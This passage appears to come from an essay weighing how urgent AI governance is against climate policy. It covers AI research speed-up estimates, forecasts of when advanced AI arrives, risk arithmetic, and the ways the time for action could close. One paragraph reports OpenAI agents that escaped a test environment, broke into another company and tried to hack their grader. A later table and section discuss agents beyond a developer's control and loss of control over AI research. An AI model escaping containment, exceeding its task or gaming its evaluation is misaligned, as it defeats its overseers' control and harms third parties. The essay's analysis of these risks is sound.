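All these trends could speed up if AI takes over the research that produces more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Infobae reported, citing Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

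More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on abilities that are easy to measure. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

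Even at the top of METR's range, progress sped up far less than the output of code did. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of a project's work and does it *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If AI does half the work on a project, the project goes at most twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work. So how far recursive self-improvement goes will depend largely on the parts of research that AI does worst. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

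Two other measurements suggest a similar rate. In a small experiment, METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that the Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

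### Forty months of lawmaking

The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(40/*D*) over those 40 months.

| Quantity | Rate of growth | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, long-run trend | Doubles every 7 months | 52-fold |
| Time horizon, faster trend | Doubles every 4 months | About 1,000-fold |
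| Time horizon, November 2026 figure | Doubles every 3.6 months | About 2,200-fold |
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | 4 to 5 times a year | 100- to 210-fold |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | About 2.5 parts per million a year | About 2 percent |

Small differences in the doubling time have large effects. Using METR's long-run figure of 196 days, about six and a half months, instead of seven months would change the increase from 52-fold to 74-fold. But on any of these figures, a law that lists particular abilities will be out of date by the time it applies. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft.

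Expert panels also struggle to keep up with AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl help write the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries. They published an update nine months after the first edition because they thought one report a year was too slow. Even yearly reports would be far more frequent than the IPCC's.

The time horizon is an index of AI ability, and nobody has worked out how to convert it into harm. Carbon dioxide is a physical stock with a known effect. If doubling it causes about 3°C of warming, a 2 percent rise eventually causes a little under 0.1°C. Comparing a 1,000-fold rise in the time horizon with a 2 percent rise in carbon dioxide therefore doesn't show that the danger from AI is growing thousands of times faster.

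The size of the increase also depends on the scale used to measure it. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *b*, the slope of METR's curve, is about 0.6. At that slope, doubling the horizon from four hours to eight raises the chance of completing an eight-hour task from 40 to 50 percent. This ten-point gain looks modest, even though a doubling of the horizon looks dramatic. Danger may also grow in jumps. Early progress from two-second to four-second tasks gave governments nothing to worry about, but a single later doubling could make a new kind of attack possible.

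### Capability and impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even a perfect measure of ability would not show how fast AI is changing the world. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as electricity and the internet did, not because they think it is unimportant. First researchers invent a method, then companies build products with it, then people start to use the products, and finally organisations rearrange their work around them. Time horizons measure progress in the early stages, but most of a technology's effects, good and bad, come in the later ones.

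Those later stages can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first, when they only replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they had redesigned whole factories, nearly 40 years after the first power stations. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further, and with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

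Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that user numbers are a good measure of impact. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. People use AI much more now, but Faster, Please! reported in May that some companies still hesitate to hand over work that models can do.

The argument has survived two years of rapid progress with some changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If a new drug needs three years of discovery and seven of testing, AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from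 ten years to seven, and further improvements in discovery would save no more time. They don't regard testing time as fixed, and want researchers to ask how regulators could test drugs faster.

They also dispute how much the benchmarks show about ability. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR has found the same weakness. Its staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can easily train a model on problems where a program checks the answer, but training it on something like choosing a research direction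 is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on the benchmarks. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that take two to four hours, while the best model on METR's tests had a horizon of about a week. The tasks and models differ, but a gap of more than ten times is hard to explain by those differences.

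Naam adds that the gap is widening, because ability on real work grows more slowly than the forecasts imply. But that ability is still growing fast. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could complete at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months, which is about METR's long-run rate. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses real projects and human judges, have risen even faster. The gap between benchmarks and real work is therefore good evidence that AI can do less today than the time horizon suggests, but weak evidence that it is improving slowly.

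The argument about diffusion is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on what models can do. If it is right, the time-pressure argument is weaker for harms, such as mass unemployment, that require millions of people or thousands of companies to change how they work. Governments would see these harms build up over years, and could slow them with rules for hospitals, banks and employers.

### Harms that need few users

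Other harms don't require wide adoption. A criminal using AI to break into a company's network doesn't need to retrain staff or wait for a regulator's approval, and a few such criminals can do widespread damage. Recursive self-improvement doesn't require wide adoption either, since it could happen inside one company.

Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 support this reply. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, nearly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com. In many of the cases, though, investigators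 only suspect that AI was used. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

The British agency's findings also give some support to the other side. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This arguably supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. But good security practice has to spread from one organisation to the next, so slow organisational change holds back defenders more than attackers.

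According to thezvi's *AI #197*, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers in early December, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Banks, hospitals and government offices will have to find and replace the old encryption in their systems, and attackers can act before they finish.

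## How soon serious harm could come

The time-pressure argument assumes that AI could cause serious harm within years. Serious harm could mean anything from a wave of cyberattacks to the end of human civilisation, and the evidence is much better for cyberattacks, which are already increasing. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research might have led to such weapons (Broad and Metz, 2026, *AI could possibly end humanity*).

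That same month Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The swarm he had in mind would be more capable than the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. There were about 1,200 of those agents, according to Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them, but nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

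Amodei's warning would put the danger between March and September 2027. He gave no probability, and the warning assumes that agents become more capable without becoming better behaved. Companies such as Anthropic have some control over both how capable agents become and how well they behave.

### What forecasters expect

Most AI timelines give dates for capabilities rather than for harm. One of the shortest comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All six authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

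Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. They projected this and other trends in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they also required a match with a smaller speed-up in May. These methods are not independent checks on one another, since several use figures from Anthropic.

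A few people think disaster could come even sooner. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking personally, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this an outlier. Most people who fear extinction from AI think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

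Others have moved in the same direction but not as far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade or more away, but he announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, and explained why in a debate that Patel published on 27 November.

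The table also includes two older forecasts. One is from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The other is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
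| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
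| Metaculus | Before November 2026 | AI that passes a two-hour test of seeming human and can assemble a model car | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2033, 75% by 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Late 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

These dates are hard to compare because the milestones differ. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds much like outperforming people at every task. The surveyed researchers' answers implied a 50 percent chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than for the other milestone.

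### Forecasts that moved both ways

Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans vary widely. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, that date had moved up to 2047. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group expected AI to pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

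Many forecasters then moved their dates later. By January 2026 the group expected AI that could program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Malcolm Murray, who helps write the International AI Safety Report, attributed the wider shift to AI's uneven performance and the great inertia of the real world. Progress looked faster again by April, when Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group moved its dates slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November.

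These forecasters publicly changed their estimates when the evidence changed, as forecasters should. But if a group's central date can move by several years within a single year, governments cannot plan around that date and should instead prepare for a wide range of dates.

Recently the forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years if the length of the tasks it could handle kept doubling every 170 days. At that point, AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially. METR's best guess is that a large speed-up had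 already happened by October 2026.

However, the speedup behind this surprise is an estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 times that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to thezvi. OpenAI has since published more detailed data about its own research, and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's, Mother Jones reported. A large part of the November shift in AI timelines therefore rests on one heavily redacted report about one company.

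In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo also forecast what AI would look like in each year up to 2026. A reviewer at Astral Codex Ten, who had volunteered on *AI 2027*, judged most of the forecast right by 2025. Of the three errors, two were events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected, namely American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy. The third was a rise in AI propaganda, which had not appeared. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that someone can forecast AI's abilities quite well and still be wrong about the harm that follows.

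### Those who think the danger is distant

Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks AI is nowhere near able to cause a catastrophe. "We are very far away," he told Broad and Metz. He would worry more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions of people than about an AI doing the same. Etzioni gave no date, so people won't be able to check his view as they will the forecasts for 2027. The two dangers overlap, since one of the main fears about AI is that it will help someone make a virus.

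Other critics think the people giving the warnings settled on their conclusion too early. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story more than a decade old. The science writer Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed this story on the public.

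Where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true, but Korman has a point about how much weight the forecasters' agreement deserves. They have repeatedly moved their dates, in both directions, but have rarely changed their minds about what will happen then. They also know each other well. Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. METR takes no money from AI companies but has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. Ten alarmed forecasts from this circle are therefore much weaker evidence than ten from people who had never met.

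Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wants people to focus on data centres and AI weapons instead of a future apocalypse. This criticizes the priorities of those who warn about extinction, but it supports the argument that time is short in one way. If AI is already doing serious harm, we don't need a forecast to show that such harm could come within years.

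### Measured warming and estimated extinction

Scientists measure carbon dioxide directly and can calculate its effect on temperature from physics. Their central estimate of that effect, reached in 1979, still holds. They can also calculate the risk of some much rarer dangers. NASA tracks asteroids and puts the risk that one threatens human existence this century at essentially zero, according to Broad and Metz.

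Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent, according to Cyprus Mail's *The artificial intelligence crash* (2026). Bryant says this risk covers the next decade. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, according to a September newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, so the estimate concerns models nobody has built yet. It reflects Hubinger's judgement of many arguments, and another expert could weigh the same arguments and reach 0.1 percent. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

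In *Mint*'s climate newsletter, Bhattacharya and Bera called odds of 10 to 25 percent within about a decade "unscientific in their mathematical basis", but thought people should take them seriously. Both points are reasonable. A judgement made without a calculation can still be the best guide available, and engineers who know a system well may notice dangers before anyone can measure them. But such a judgement is imprecise, and a government should not treat 10 percent and 25 percent as different findings.

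Estimates of extinction from climate change also depend on judgement. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. John Halstead (not the Halstead of the AI Futures Project) puts the indirect risk from climate change at about 1 in 100,000, according to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. Both men could draw on the same physics, but their climate estimates differ by a factor of 100 because physicists can predict how warm the world will be but not whether societies will collapse as a result.

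Climate scientists can trace the effects of emissions through warming to many kinds of damage before they have to guess, while AI researchers can measure what a model does in a test but have to guess at the next step. Broad and Metz reported that Ord, in a recent review of the risks in his book, saw many changes affecting AI over the past few years but no clear overall direction in the risk.

### The reply from the climate side

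Some people who work on climate object to the comparison because climate change is already causing harm. Chico Harlan wrote about the two dangers in a September New York Times article, which The Star also ran as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Harlan reports that Leah Stokes, an environmental policy scholar, calls the danger from climate change more tangible than that from AI, and points to that summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and August's disaster in Nepal. *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (Prideaux, 2026) describes people excitedly discussing a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI when the floods in Nepal had already dropped out of the news.

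Writing after floods in California, Aronoff (2026) argues in *Climate Politics Must Reckon with a Climate That Is Already Deadly* that politics can no longer be about avoiding a future crisis. Climate policy was already too late for the people who died in those floods and in heatwaves. If Aronoff is right, proponents of the time-pressure argument are wrong to say that climate change allows decades to act.

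Katherine Richardson, who studies the limits of the Earth's natural systems at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection, telling Harlan that nobody should assume warming will follow a predictable path, because parts of the Earth system reinforce one another. Almost all human progress took place within a narrow range of temperatures, so nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. Like those who warn about AI, Richardson fears that people could lose control of what they have started.

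Her concern is partly about tipping points, levels of warming beyond which a large natural system keeps changing even if temperatures stop rising. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated these levels in *Science* in 2022. Their best estimates were 1.5°C of warming for the West Antarctic ice sheet (range 1 to 3°C) and 3.5°C for the Amazon rainforest (range 2 to 6°C). The table's rough dates are based on the lower ends of such ranges, so they show how early each change could begin, not when it is likely to. The date for the Atlantic current that warms Europe comes from the earliest published estimates and is very speculative. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that this current would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

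| Event | Earliest start | How long the change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Die-off of tropical coral reefs | Under way | About 10 years |
| Irreversible melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Possibly already | 500 to 13,000 years |
| Collapse of the Atlantic current | About 2037 | 15 to 300 years |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | Around 2050 | 50 to 200 years |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 2027, on the AI Futures Project's forecast | Unknown |

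The damage from most of these tipping points would come long after the AI in the forecasts, but the last chance to prevent it may come much sooner. People may already have made the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet unavoidable, although the resulting sea level rise would take centuries. Judged by the time left to prevent harm, climate change is no less urgent than AI. But the slow rise would give people generations to move cities away from the coast, and there is no guarantee of similar time to adapt after dangerous AI arrives.

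AI might also allow some time. Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described to Harlan a gradual route to disaster, in which people automate one process after another until the whole system runs itself, and then something goes wrong. In that case the early steps would be visible for years, although Baum adds that people tend to get used to dangers that build up slowly.

### The chance that rules come too late

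Governments do not need to know when dangerous AI will arrive to decide whether to hurry. They need to know how likely it is to arrive before their rules apply. Call that event *A*, and call severe harm *H*. The chance that harm comes because the rules were late is then

P(*A* and *H*) = P(*A*) × P(*H* given *A*)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of severe harm if the capability arrives first. This number, like the others in the table, is only an illustration.

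| Timelines | Chance that the capability arrives before the rules | Chance of severe harm if it does | Chance that rules come too late to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Long | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

Someone with long timelines would estimate a tenth of the risk that someone with short ones would. Even so, a 0.5 percent risk, or 1 in 200, is high if the harm is a catastrophe. Long timelines therefore weaken the premise but do not refute it.

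The first column of percentages depends on how fast rules are made as well as how fast AI develops. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, so on his view a rule that takes two years to write faces roughly the medium case. His median date for full automation is 2040. The Montreal Protocol took 15 years from the first warning about CFCs, and an AI treaty that took 15 years from now would arrive in 2041. An intelligence explosion and full automation are different milestones, but a person with fairly long AI timelines can still think that treaties move too slowly.

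If the first credible warning about AI came in 2023 and governance took 26 years, as it did for climate, binding rules would apply in 2049. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey thought it more likely than not that machines would outperform people at every task by then. If they also thought such machines were dangerous, they could conclude that AI governance should be faster than climate policy was without accepting any of the forecasts for 2027.

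Etzioni and Amodei disagree most about that condition. If the chance of severe harm is 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the three results fall to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005 percent. One reason to choose a low number is that capability does not always lead to use. Broad and Metz point out that several states have probably been able to make anthrax weapons for decades, but fear of retaliation has held them back. Deterrence works less well on a small group that does not expect to survive, and there is no reason to think it would work on an AI system. The chance of harm may also fall if AI takes longer to arrive, because there would be more time to improve defences. The table leaves this out, so it probably overstates the risk in the long case.

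The formula also gives a rough value for acting faster. If quicker legislation cut the chance that the capability arrives first from 50 to 20 percent, the risk would fall by 3 percentage points if the rules worked perfectly, or by 1.5 points if they prevented only half the harm. Under long timelines, the same proportional cut would lower the chance from 5 to 2 percent and the risk by only 0.3 points, even with perfect rules. A government that believes in long timelines should therefore be willing to give up only about a tenth as much for the same gain in speed.

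## What would end the time for effective action

The time-pressure argument also assumes that after some point effective action is no longer possible. Whether there is such a point, and when it comes, depends on the measure and the harm it is meant to prevent. In a house fire, an extinguisher works for the first minute or two, a fire engine for perhaps half an hour, and the residents can escape for as long as the stairs are clear.

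AI and climate change each have many windows for effective action. Several of the windows for AI depend on who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model.

| Harm | Measure | What closes the window |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a new model to break into companies | Keep the model's weights private | Someone publishes or steals the weights, or releases a similar model |
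| Criminals use a new model to break into companies | Repair the software they attack | Attackers find the flaw first |
| AI agents escape their developer's control | Switch them off | The agents run on computers the developer cannot reach |
| The West Antarctic ice sheet melts | Cut emissions | Warming makes the melting irreversible, which may already have happened |
| Rising seas flood coastal cities | Move the cities | The water arrives, over centuries |

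*Climate tipping points*, a 2019 paper by Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, proposed a test for whether people still have time to act. It divides the time people need to react to an alert, *τ*, by the time left to avoid a bad outcome, *T*. If *τ*/*T* is greater than 1, people have lost control. This is close to the condition that *s* + *d* must not exceed *T*, but *s* + *d* ends when a rule comes into force, whereas *τ* runs until the rule has achieved its aim. The paper put the reaction time for climate at 30 years or more, because the world would need at least that long to reach net zero emissions. A company can switch off an AI model on the day a rule comes into force, so the same *T* leaves more time to make rules for AI than for climate, as long as the company still controls the model.

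Lenton and colleagues also multiplied *τ*/*T* by the probability and size of the damage to measure how serious an emergency is. This score grows without limit as *T* approaches zero, even though by then the planned action would be too late to work. A very high score can therefore mean either that people should hurry or that they should try something else.

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people could lose most of their influence over the outcome years before any AI takes power. This influence might also decline gradually, in which case no single date would mark its loss.

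People also use the word "window" for deadlines, tipping points and political openings. A deadline is a date someone has chosen, and it may fall well before or after a measure stops working. A tipping point is a feature of the system, not of any measure. A political opening is a period in which enough politicians are willing to act. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress's chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". They meant a political opening, and no AI harm had become impossible to prevent that month.

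### Losing control of AI research

Recursive self-improvement could end the time for effective action by producing AI systems faster than people can understand or correct them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how this might happen. As AI systems get better at research, they act as a larger and faster workforce that builds still better systems.

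Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1, improvements become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation. The EU's AI Act took 40 months to make. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it would in more than 30 years at today's pace.

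Chan and colleagues say these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Experiments need computing power and training runs can take three months or more, but nobody knows how much either would slow progress. They also think productivity gains so far are too small to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

People could lose control of AI research and development without any AI resisting them. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), this could happen if companies employ fewer researchers, if those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the code or become careless under time pressure, or if AI produces results that people find hard to follow.

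Some losses of control are reversible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses a three-level scale by Stix and colleagues. Deviations are failures that people can contain easily. Bounded loss of control does severe damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent. Nobody has observed a strict loss of control, and the argument that one could happen rests on reasoning about how systems far more capable than today's would behave. It is the most serious way the time for effective action could end, but also the one with the least direct evidence.

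It would also be hard to see coming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet researchers doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One thought a more concrete line would have less to do with the explosion people fear. Trigger rules, however, need a measurable threshold. Governments may have to settle for an imperfect one, such as the share of a company's research that AI does unsupervised, and accept some false alarms.

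### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore calls such releases irreversible. It estimated in February that the best closed models, whose weights are private, were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests.

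Closed models have a shorter lead over open ones in cybersecurity. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a new closed model is dangerously good at hacking, governments that want to keep this ability from the public may have only about half a year before open models match it, unless their rules also bind the developers of open models.

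However, a gap between release dates does not show how much time secrecy gains. A skilled attacker may steal a model or pay for access instead of waiting for its release. A small hospital may be unable to use an open model after its release, or may use it to find a flaw but never install the fix. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore asks anyone who claims that a restriction gains time to say who it delays and what protection others can put in place meanwhile.

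Falling costs spread AI abilities even when no company publishes anything. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on a test of difficult science questions. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. At the faster rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $32 in a year.

Training costs fall too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will therefore apply to more and more developers, and eventually perhaps to private individuals.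 Limiting the rule to the most capable models of the day keeps it practical for longer, because few companies can afford to build them. Governments may therefore still be able to regulate the most capable models after it is too late to contain the abilities of older ones.

Once a model is public, the time for effective action on it has passed, but governments can still act on the next model. Published models may also become less dangerous as people fix the weaknesses the models could be used to exploit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted in February that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the models that existed then, but little about later ones. By the autumn, attackers were using cheap open models in the cyberattacks that the British authorities described.

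### Dependence

Lock-in is a state that becomes hard or impossible to leave once investment, habits or power depend on it. If a hospital replaces its record-keeping staff with AI and changes its mind a year later, it can probably hire some of them back. After ten years, few people may still know how to do the work, and the hospital would have to train new staff before it could stop using the AI.

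Dependence on AI can also make it politically too late to act. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that opposition to slowing them down becomes too strong to overcome. The United States shows signs of this. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump resists rules that might hinder the industry, partly because he thinks it drives the American stock market. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

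But AI's growth has also created opponents. In an exit poll at the November midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. An industry can therefore grow without becoming harder to regulate, at least while it is still building things that its neighbours dislike.

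Whether dependence on AI has made it too late to act is partly a matter of values, because it is too late once acting would do unacceptable harm. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may accept a recession to prevent one, while someone who doubts this will not. They could agree on how much harm giving up AI would do and still disagree about whether it is too late.

Bad rules can also be hard to change. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that time is running out to set up basic rules and safety standards, but raises the concern that the EU's AI Act came too early and may tie institutions to the wrong approach. The Act will be difficult to amend.

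### Power to block the rules

AI could also give a few companies or officials enough power to stop others from governing it. Chan and colleagues point out that courts, legislatures and rival states can check a powerful actor only while that actor cannot vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. An intelligence explosion might let one state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, but they could do without many of them if AI took over those jobs.

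Most of this is prediction, but the Centre for Future Generations notes that large technology companies have already repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions during negotiations. Such threats are stronger when a region depends more on the service, so dependence on AI would make AI companies more powerful. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump on AI regulation, but its measures were largely voluntary. Two months later voters gave control of both chambers of Congress to the Democrats, who intend to regulate AI, so voters could still replace lawmakers through elections.

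Governments have broken up private concentrations of power before, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. They could do so again while courts and police still obey them. If a small group controlled AI systems that did the work of the police and army, everyone else might permanently lose the ability to take effective action.

Efforts to stop AI from spreading can make this problem worse. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the most capable models, criminals will find them harder to get, but those companies will gain power over everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues list wider distribution of decision-making power as one benefit of open models. Governments therefore cannot preserve the time to act on every risk by restricting access as much as possible.

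### How climate windows close

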